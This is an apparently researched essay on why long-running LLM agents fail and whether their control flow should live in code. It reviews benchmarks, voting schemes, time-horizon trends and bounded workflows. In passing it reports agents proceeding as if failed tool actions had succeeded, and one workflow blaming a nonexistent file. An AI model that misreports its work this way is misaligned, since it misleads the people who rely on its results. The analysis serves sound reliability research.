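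| What happens at each of the 100 steps | Chance that the whole run succeeds |
|---|---|
| No check | 37% |
| The check catches 90% of errors and allows one retry | 90% |
| The same check also rejects 5% of correct results | 85% |
| The same check, but the retry repeats the mistake half the time | 58% |
| The same check, but it runs at only half of the steps | 57% |

Control flow matters in the last row. If code runs the check after every step, the calculation for the full check applies. If a prompt asks the model to check its work, running each check is one more control decision for the model, and a model that skips half of its checks loses most of the benefit. A check also has to come before the step takes effect, unless the step is reversible. For example, an agent has to check an irreversible payment before sending it.

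### Repeated trials on current agents

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. The agent talks to a customer or colleague played by another model, and changes records through tools. Code then checks the records, and a run fails if any change is wrong, missing or unwanted.

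| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra's results vary less from run to run. Astra solved nearly half of the tasks every time and succeeded in about 21% of runs on the rest. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only a few every time and succeeded in about 48% of runs on the others. Kimi-K3 might suit a company that can recognise correct results and undo failed attempts, but Astra is safer for work that nobody reviews.

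Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, whose opening request is fixed but whose later replies can differ between runs. Real customers vary too, so this is reasonable for a test of deployed agents, but it means the figures don't isolate the model's own inconsistency.

Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their most visible problem. On average, 80% were classed as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, including runs in which the agent carried on as if the action had worked. Only 3% were plain omissions, in which the agent looked up what it needed but never made the required change. These labels come from rules applied to the traces, and a tool error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Still, they suggest that an agent's reliability depends heavily on recovery, which the simple formula $a^s$ leaves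 out.

τ-bench, Sierra's 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced the practice of scoring agents on whether they succeed in all $k$ runs of a task. Sierra reports that early agents based on models such as GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and on about 25% when they had to succeed in all eight runs of the same task. τ²-bench, a 2025 successor, also lets the simulated user take actions. On its retail tasks, a model trained for *LOGIGEN* (2026) scored 81.6% on one run and 56.1% on all four runs.

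In March 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added voice conversations and a harder kind of task, in which the agent has to find the company's rules before it can follow them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking version, which has 97 tasks and 698 documents. Some of the tools the agent needs appear only in those documents. GPT-5.2 had the best single-run result, 25.5%, and no system solved more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four runs. Searching was only part of the difficulty, because even when the researchers put the necessary documents in the context, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached only 39.7%. Both models are now old, so these scores are better evidence of how hard the tasks are than of how well current agents perform.

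Coding agents show the same gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task in all three runs rather than at least one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks, using three open-weight models. One, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Its successes were therefore heavily concentrated on certain tasks, but it solved many others in some runs and not all.

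Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs differed even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness by making the model always choose the likeliest next token. The differences arose because the servers' arithmetic varies slightly with how they group and schedule requests. Two runs often separated within the first few percent of their tokens, and after that each had a different context and could take a different path. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, two runs of the same model at temperature zero gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks.

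This noise also affects comparisons between agents. In the 60,000 runs, the benchmark score from a single pass could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the resulting advice to use about nine passes to detect a two-point improvement and four times as many, about 36, to detect a one-point improvement. Many published claims that a prompt or agent design is better are based on a single pass.

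### Are agents becoming more consistent?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to answer this. It uses four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result. Robustness is whether the agent still works when a tool fails or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks important rules and how much harm follows.

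They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require web browsing and working with files, and from τ-bench's airline tasks. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, which were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

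Part of that conclusion follows from how they define reliability. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy, so for a task with success rate $p$, outcome consistency is

$$(2p-1)^2,$$

averaged over the tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it in 60% of runs drops from 1 to 0.04. This is a fair description of its consistency, but few users would say that it had become less reliable. On Princeton's online dashboard, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a consistency of 0.69, slightly above the 0.65 of one with 80.8% accuracy. The agent at the top of the list has 83.1% accuracy and a consistency of 0.77. If the question is how many tasks an agent can be trusted to finish every time, $\text{pass}^k$ is the better measure, and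 it would probably show more progress.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that repeated runs of a task used a similar mix of actions in different orders, as one would expect if the model can identify which tools a task needs but generates a new sequence each time. The varying order makes it harder to check afterwards whether a run followed the rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem.

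In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with timeouts and error messages that the researchers deliberately introduced, but many did noticeably worse when the same request was phrased differently. Li and colleagues found that failures to recover from tool problems dominated their failed runs, so the good result for tool faults may depend on which faults are tested.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would look fine on average. Their severity measure has a milder version of the same problem. It averages over the runs that broke a rule and weights a severe violation only four times as heavily as a minor one, though the real difference between an untidy record and a leaked customer file is surely larger. The baseline test, with 26 airline tasks run five times each, also had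 only about a 12% chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) showed that an unreliable model can be part of a system that makes no mistakes over a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. A model working alone with an error rate of one in 1,000 moves would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average.

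The MAKER system uses GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and each call produces a single move. The prompt contains the strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Code repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the new position to the next call. It throws away replies that are very long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong.

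If each vote is right with probability $p$, and the wrong votes all go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins by a lead of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so tasks with many more steps would need only slightly more voting at each step. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

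The researchers had to know beforehand what counted as a step, how many steps there would be, and the right answer for each position. Knowing the answers let them measure the model's error rate and choose the required lead in votes. They also needed a complete strategy, which they put in every prompt. The method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, since otherwise more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

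MAKER is a very pure developer-defined workflow, because the model makes no control decisions. But a fixed sequence alone would have failed early, because the model would still have made errors within the steps. Voting removed those errors, and the fixed sequence made voting possible by limiting each vote to a small question with one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could also have solved the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they leave finding the plan mostly to future work.

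Voting also depends on mistakes being independent. Patel and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five agents would reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%. But if all five make the same mistake in one case out of 100, the error rate can't fall below 1%. In the Hanoi experiment, two test runs on 10,000 sample positions had no errors in common. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds. Agents probably share more errors on business tasks, which can involve ambiguous policy documents, than on a puzzle.

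### What deployed systems do about it

Companies that use agents mostly keep the runs short. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent works independently within each stage but doesn't choose the order of the stages.

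Among the 60 deployed systems for which respondents gave a figure, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. This helps because errors compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, and a person can then catch a mistake before the agent builds another ten steps on it.

Pan and colleagues report that reliability is the biggest challenge in developing agents. In their survey, 38% of practitioners ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category covers reliability, robustness and scalability, so the survey doesn't show how many had reliability alone in mind. In the interviews, teams said they deliberately limited what their agents could do to gain more control.

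The study can't show that structured workflows made these systems succeed. The researchers found their first interviewees through their professional networks, and recruited survey respondents partly through events at Berkeley, where many of the researchers work. All the systems they analysed had at least reached a pilot, so teams whose agents failed earlier are missing, whatever design they used. Data collection ended in November 2025, and some teams may since have started allowing longer runs with newer models.

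Teams also limited the damage a bad run could do. One agent that investigates software outages can read the production system but not change it, and writes reports for engineers to act on. Other teams required a person's approval at critical steps, or gave an agent only the permissions of the employee using it. Only one of the 20 let its agent explore without a set path. That team kept the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, and tested every change automatically before it went live.

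## Are these failures separate from reasoning?

Whether developers will always need to fix an agent's steps in advance depends on why agents fail. If agents skip pages and stop early because they reason poorly, better models should eventually make this precaution unnecessary. *Blueprint First, Model Second* instead attributes unpredictable behaviour to the way developers build agents, and states that the source "is not a flaw in the agent's intelligence".

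The claim that control failures are "orthogonal" to reasoning can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A run can reason well at each step and still fail | A clear example of such a run |
| Skill at reasoning does not predict skill at control | Scores for many models on both skills, with little correlation |
| Better models cannot remove the failures | A proof that some errors must remain, or a failure rate that stops falling as models improve |

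None of these claims implies the others. Suppose a model writes seven good summaries but never fetches page 5. The run fails despite good work within its steps, but models that reason better might still skip fewer pages, and next year's model might skip none.

The example also depends on what counts as a step. Moving from page 4 to page 6 was itself a reasoning mistake, so the first claim is only interesting if it is about the work inside the steps, such as reading and summarising a page.

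### The argument that better models are not enough

Qi and colleagues make the fullest case for the claim that better models cannot remove the failures. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When a model controls an agent, each control decision is a sample from a probability distribution.
2. Each decision therefore has some chance of being wrong.
3. Over a long run these chances accumulate, so a fully correct run becomes less and less likely.
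4. A stronger model lowers the chance of error per decision, but never to zero.
5. A programming language carries out loops and branches exactly.
6. So any structure that developers know before the run belongs in code.

They use the same reasoning against the usual remedies. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format guarantees a well-formed request for the next step, but that request can still skip a page. Letting the model reflect and retry helps, but the model then decides whether to retry, and it can get that decision wrong too.

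The argument doesn't really depend on sampling, because the most likely token can be wrong even at temperature zero. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5 digests at temperature zero. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit number through 64 rounds of arithmetic. The model had a tool for each operation and had to make 196 tool calls in the right order while copying four large numbers from round to round. In seven of the longer runs, it skipped from round 39 to round 48, and none of those runs produced the right digest. An error that recurs at the same place is systematic, so taking a vote among several attempts would do little to remove it.

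The chance of error also varies widely between steps. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the solution strategy for long puzzles and found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps, so the number of hard steps matters more than the total number. Suppose that five steps in a run of 100 each fail 10% of the time and the other 95 never fail. The run succeeds 59% of the time, about the same as if every step failed 0.5% of the time (61%). Adding another 100 easy steps would leave the success rate at 59%, but with evenly spread errors, adding 100 steps would cut it from 61% to 37%.

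### Mistakes that the agent repairs

Errors accumulate only if nothing corrects them. Besides checking each step, an agent can check the whole job before it finishes. If there are 100 pages instead of eight, and the model has a 1% chance of skipping each one, about 63% of runs will skip at least one page. If the model counts its summaries before writing the report, and in 95% of the runs with gaps it notices and fetches every missing page, only about 3% of runs still fail. With 1,000 pages, nearly every run skips something, but the failure rate rises only to 5%, because it now depends on the final count and hardly at all on the length of the run.

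This works because a late summary, unlike a late approval for a payment, is as good as an early one.

Agents do not reliably make such repairs by themselves. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared ways of choosing actions in predictable, fully structured environments. Agents that reasoned one step at a time made mistakes early and rarely recovered, while agents that looked ahead and evaluated whole sequences of actions recovered consistently, no matter where they made their first mistake. This counts against the idea that control has nothing to do with reasoning, because more reasoning about what to do next helped the agents recover.

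A stronger model, meanwhile, can gain a lot without ever reaching an error rate of zero. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the usual calculation about compounding errors around and ask how long a run can be before its chance of success falls to one half. If every step succeeds with probability $p$ and nothing repairs an error, the answer is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

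If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693 steps, so reducing the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible run about ten times as long. Qi and colleagues are right that errors still compound, but on a task of fixed length they can become too rare to matter.

### When choosing the next step takes judgement

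Code executes a loop exactly as written, even when the loop is wrong. bsuh, who also wants control flow in code, warns that an agent built this way is "just a fast way to reach the wrong conclusion" without aggressive error detection.

Some branches also depend on a judgement that only the model can make. If a program repeats the line "revise the report" until the model rates the report good enough, a wrong rating will end the loop too early or too late.

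*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents fail, distinguishes two kinds of planning error. In one, the agent understands the goal but breaks it into incomplete or badly ordered steps. In the other, it has a suitable plan but takes a wrong action, such as running a command with the wrong option. Badly ordered steps are a failure of reasoning that produces a malformed path, so at least part of control is reasoning.

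Qi and colleagues allow for this in their design. A function can ask the model which stage should come next and branch on the answer, and an open-ended task can run in a loop where the program sets the maximum number of steps and the model chooses each one. In both cases the model makes control decisions within limits. This leaves an argument that is narrower than the opening premise about sampling suggests, but still useful: if a developer could have specified the right next step before the run, asking the model to choose it adds a possible point of failure without any benefit.

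### Giving the model the plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether agents fail only because they plan badly by separating planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). If so, a model with a perfect plan should not fail.

Each model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

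Larger models lasted longer, even though the small ones could already do a single step nearly perfectly. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the history so that some of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors.

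However, versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Telling a model to recheck its total worked less well. It helped some models at first but filled their context sooner, and other models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

The researchers also gave the models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

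Models that answer without first writing out their reasoning ("no-CoT") have since improved a great deal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-6 Astra, answering this way, probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The gains were clear on tasks with sequential steps, such as following a chain of lookups. The same group had earlier forecast that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

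These experiments show that failures on long tasks can have causes other than bad planning. They provide less evidence about control, because the program supplied each word in turn and the model could not skip one or stop early. The model's errors were wrong totals. In a developer-defined workflow, the same errors could still occur within a step unless the code also did the adding.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in real agents by reading notes on failed runs from three benchmarks. They estimate that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimate is rough because it is often unclear which step of a real task went wrong.

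### Losing count while doing the work correctly

A follow-up experiment more closely resembles an agent losing its place. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. The model ran at temperature zero and answered without reasoning first. For each record, it had to state how many records it had processed, copy a code and add two numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately.

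The model counted correctly all 8,000 times across 20 runs. It was worse at recognising duplicates. Before step 200 it wrongly called a new record a duplicate once in 3,860 chances, but afterwards it did so 39 times in 3,740. An agent that made this kind of mistake would wrongly conclude that it had already fetched a page and skip it.

Serval then put irrelevant text before each record. The model lost count in all 20 runs, and in one set of runs 63% of its lines had the wrong count. It still copied codes and added numbers about as well as before. This is good evidence that a model can do each step correctly while losing track of where it is in the run.

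Two more tests suggest that telling the model its current position helps more than repeating its instructions. When Serval made one count in the history ten too high, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model recovered within two steps every time. Repeating the rules before each record did not help in the same way, and the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in every run.

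The model is small and did not reason before answering, so a current model might well keep count despite the irrelevant text. The counter is also very easy to maintain, since the model can continue the pattern 1, 2, 3 without understanding it.

### Longer tasks under the model's own control

Model-controlled runs keep getting longer, which is the best evidence against pessimism about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and agents are usually several times faster than people.

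In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR published its newest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

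METR runs these agents in ordinary scaffolds such as ReAct, Claude Code and Codex, with limits on tokens and time. The model decides what to do next and when it has finished. The horizon is still growing, but it should have stopped by now if control errors put a fixed limit on the length of such runs. The models must therefore be making fewer serious mistakes, repairing more of them, or both.

The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

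How far the trend applies to ordinary work is also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones.

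The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Deciding what to do next in open-ended research takes similar judgement. If agents choose badly there, a fixed program is unlikely to help, because nobody knows the right steps in advance.

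METR deliberately leaves out repetitive jobs, which is a bigger limitation for the question of control. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since anyone could divide them among many workers. Summarising eight pages and testing an application against 200 files of requirements are both jobs of this kind. A model with a horizon of a week could therefore still miss one of the 200 files.

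Current models still get worse as sequences grow. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds where events unfold in stages. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences, although longer sequences also contain more physics to get wrong. GPT-6 Astra held up best when it ran in Codex CLI, which suggests that the software around a model can matter even when it leaves the model in control.

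### Success rates and guarantees

Pai and Xian argue from their MD5 experiment that a model can run a long, exact procedure itself if it has the right context. Engineers usually assume that such a procedure needs a hand-written controller that confines the model to small tasks, but Pai and Xian consider this unnecessary. Their argument implies that developers should need less of this scaffolding as models improve.

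Their model produced the right digest in 21 of the 34 runs that produced any digest, although it uses only about 5.5 billion parameters per token. If each call had been right 99% of the time, with no repairs, only 14% of runs would have succeeded. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context mattered most. Without that reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls, either by looping or by finishing too early.

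But another 71 runs on the same provider's service ended without a digest. Some were development runs that the researchers aborted, and others looped or stopped early. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 62% to 20%. On a second provider's service, the same model produced two digests, both wrong, and 71 other runs ended without one. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes control such a procedure, but it doesn't show that a model should, since a short program that called the same tools would have got the order right every time.

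A newer model would surely do better, but a high success rate is still different from a guarantee. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which is enough to work out its $\beta$. The last column below uses the same $\beta$ for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

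| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The figures for 99% and above are only illustrations. METR doesn't report horizons at such high success rates, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The zeros come from the shape of the curve, which never quite reaches 100%, so they don't prove that every model must sometimes fail. But the table does show how both sides can be right, because the better model handles tasks about 17 times as long at every success rate below 100%, yet neither model is certain to succeed at any length.

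How much the difference matters depends on how much harm a failure does and how hard it is to prevent. Skipping one web page in 100,000 runs hardly matters, but paying an invoice without the required approval might, and a developer can rule that out with a few lines of code. The case for writing known structure as a program therefore holds even if models become reliable, as long as the program is correct and easy to write.

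### What a fair comparison should find

The first of the three meanings of "orthogonal" holds. It needs only one clear example, and in Serval's runs, counting failed while the rest of the work stayed about as good as before.

The second does not hold as stated, because larger models and models that reason before answering were better at carrying out long procedures. Reasoning and control may still be only loosely linked. The four leading models of 2025 that Sinha and colleagues tested differed by a factor of 18 in the number of steps they could manage. Qi and colleagues also report that agents tend to forget procedural rules, such as running a code checker before saving a change, sooner than naming conventions. That would suggest a separate skill, but they did not measure it. A proper test would measure reasoning and control separately in many models, and none of these studies does so.

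The third claim is true only if it is about guarantees. Nobody has shown that the failure rate stops falling as models improve, and METR's measurements suggest that it keeps falling.

If the argument for moving control into code is right, it should make a visible difference when the model stays the same. A fair comparison would give one model the same task, tools and budget, once in an agent loop and once inside a program. The argument predicts the following:

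| What to measure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Skipped, repeated or misordered steps that the program fixes | Almost none in the program, whichever model it calls |
| Quality of the work within each step | About the same in both |
| Difference between the two as tasks get longer | It grows |
| Difference between the two as models get stronger | It shrinks |
| Tasks whose steps nobody can specify in advance | The program has no advantage, or does worse |

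The second row is easy to overlook. A program usually gives each model call a shorter context, which may improve the summaries. If the program performs better only because of those summaries, the gain comes from the shorter context rather than the change in what controls the steps.

Serval's reminders are a reason to add a third version, in which the model still chooses every step but code maintains the checklist of finished pages. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also attributes much of the trouble on long tasks to agents' poor record-keeping. If the checklist prevents most of the skipped and repeated pages, developers could supply one and still let the model choose each step.

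## How a developer-defined workflow limits a run

A run is bounded if one can state, before it starts, the most model calls, tool calls, time and money it can use, and the set of paths it can take. An agent loop limited to 30 turns makes at most 30 model calls, but the model can request several tools in one turn, so the limit doesn't cap tool calls. The limit also rules out very few paths, because the model can write any sequence of requests that fits in 30 turns. A developer-defined workflow can be bounded in all these respects if the developer limits every step that can repeat.

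### Eight pages with a limit on every step

The earlier program for summarising eight pages had a fixed loop but no way to deal with a failed fetch or an unusable summary. This version allows three attempts to fetch each page, and two attempts at each summary and at the report:

```
def attempt(limit, step, check, input):
    for i in range(limit):
        result = step(input)
        if check(result): return result
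    raise StepFailed(step, input)        # the failure exit

summaries = []
for url in urls:                         # eight addresses
    page = attempt(3, fetch, has_text, url)
    summaries.append(attempt(2, summarise, right_format, page))
report = attempt(2, write_report, right_format, summaries)
```

The function `attempt` runs a step and checks the result. If the result passes, the program moves on. Otherwise, `attempt` runs the step again, up to a set limit. If no try passes, it raises an error that ends the run and names the failed step. A fetched page passes if it contains text. A summary or report passes if it has the required format, such as a title followed by at most 200 words. `summarise` and `write_report` each make one model call.

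In the worst case, every page arrives on the third attempt, and every summary and the report pass on the second. The run then makes 24 fetches and 18 model calls, compared with eight fetches and nine model calls if nothing goes wrong. The program can also limit time and money. Suppose it abandons a fetch after 10 seconds and a model call after 60, and limits the length of each prompt and reply so that a model call costs at most 5 cents.

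| Step | Most attempts | Longest total time | Highest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 8 × 3 = 24 | 4 minutes | none |
| Model call | 8 × 2 + 2 = 18 | 18 minutes | 90 cents |

The whole run therefore takes at most about 22 minutes and costs at most 90 cents. These limits hold only if nothing inside a step repeats. Some libraries for calling models retry failed requests automatically, and with two retries per call, the 18 calls become 54.

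The limits also affect how often the run fails. If each fetch fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, a run that tries each of eight pages once has a 57% chance of losing at least one. Allowing three attempts per page reduces that to 0.8%. But if page 5 no longer exists, all three attempts fail and the extra two only waste time.

### Bounded, deterministic and correct

A run is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same path. A bounded run may not be deterministic. In the workflow above, each page can succeed in six ways, because it may take one, two or three fetches and one or two summaries. The whole run can succeed in $6^8 \times 2$ ways, or about 3.4 million, all of which process the pages in order and write the report last. A deterministic run can also be unbounded, as when a program counts upwards forever.

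A bounded run can also produce a wrong result, since a summary can have the right format and the wrong facts. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, gives a formula for this. Let $p_v$ be the chance that an output of step $v$ is really correct once it has passed its check. If the errors are independent, the chance that every output is correct is at least

$$\prod_v p_v.$$

A $p_v$ of 95% for each of the eight summaries and the report guarantees only a 63% chance that all nine are correct. Code can check a format almost perfectly, but checking facts often takes another model, which makes its own mistakes.

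### An expert's procedure as code

*Blueprint First, Model Second* describes Alibaba's Source Code Agent, which the company uses to diagnose software failures. An expert's procedure becomes a program, which an engine runs in an isolated environment with limits on processor time, memory and network use.

One of these programs handles Java servers that run out of memory. It identifies the server, confirms that it no longer receives users' requests, and takes a heap dump, which is a copy of the server's memory. It then analyses the dump while searching the logs, compares the findings, and looks for similar past incidents. The program calls the model only twice, once to explain the likely cause and once to suggest a fix. An engineer reviews the resulting draft before anyone acts on it.

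The developer can give a step a precondition, which must be true before the step runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. For example, taking a heap dump briefly freezes the server, so the precondition is that the server is out of use. Before Alibaba added this precondition, about six incidents per quarter involved a dump from a server that was still handling requests, and afterwards there were none. This is the company's own before-and-after count, but the drop is easy to explain, since the engine won't run the command unless the precondition is met.

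A second program, which investigates crashes in an Android app, searches the version history for changes that might have caused the crash. If it finds none, a postcondition prevents the engine from producing a draft. When the researchers removed this condition as a test, the workflow attributed the crash to a file that did not exist.

Such conditions stop the run at a named step instead of letting a likely mistake happen, and an engineer can take over from there. But they cover only the hazards someone anticipated. An expert had to know that heap dumps freeze servers before the program could guard against that.

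### Functions that call the model

In LLM-as-Code, the design by Qi and colleagues, each model call is an ordinary function. The developer declares the function's inputs and output type and describes its task. The system turns these into a prompt, calls the model and converts the reply to the declared type.

The structure of the calls also determines what the model reads. A running function has the full context of every function above it in the call chain. When it returns, its caller keeps only a short summary of what the function did.

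Suppose each of the eight pages has 10,000 tokens and each short summary has 100. In an agent loop, the context contains about 80,000 tokens of web pages by the time the model summarises page 8. In LLM-as-Code, the call that summarises page 8 contains that page and the seven earlier summaries, which total 10,700 tokens, plus the task description.

A function that calls many others accumulates their summaries, so its context grows with the number of steps. Qi and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the length of the context depends only on how deeply the calls are nested. With 1,000 pages, the last call would have nearly 100,000 tokens of summaries, though that is still far less than 10 million tokens of pages.

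The developer doesn't have to specify every call before the run, since a function can call more functions if the model's output indicates that the task needs more work. Qi and colleagues prefer this to a graph that the developer draws in advance, because the program can adapt to results during the run.

This flexibility makes the bound much looser. If every function can call at most ten others, and the calls can go three levels below the first, a run could make $1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$ calls, even if a typical run needs only 20. Unless both the number of calls per function and the depth of the calls are limited, the run has no bound.

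Qi and colleagues cap the number of steps in open-ended tasks, but their pseudocode for rewriting a function that fails its tests sets no limit on attempts. If the model never writes a version that passes, the program will keep prompting it for another.

### Fixed graphs and their time limits

Wei proposes a stricter design in which the plan is a directed acyclic graph. Its nodes are steps, its arrows show which steps depend on which, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A planner, which may be a model, creates the graph, and the graph cannot change during execution.

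Each step is a small state machine, meaning it is always in one of a fixed set of states and can move between them only in specified ways. A step is pending until the steps it depends on have finished. It then becomes ready, runs, and ends as executed, failed, cancelled or skipped, after which it cannot change state.

Each step $v$ has a time limit $\tau_v$ and a maximum number of retries $b_v$. If no step waits for human approval, a graph takes at most

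$$\sum_v \tau_v\,(b_v + 1).$$

For the eight-page task this is $8 \times 10 \times 3 + 9 \times 60 \times 2 = 1{,}320$ seconds, the same 22 minutes as before. But no page depends on another, so the system can process all eight at once. The worst case is then the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps, which is 30 seconds for a fetch, 120 for a summary and 120 for the report, or four and a half minutes in total.

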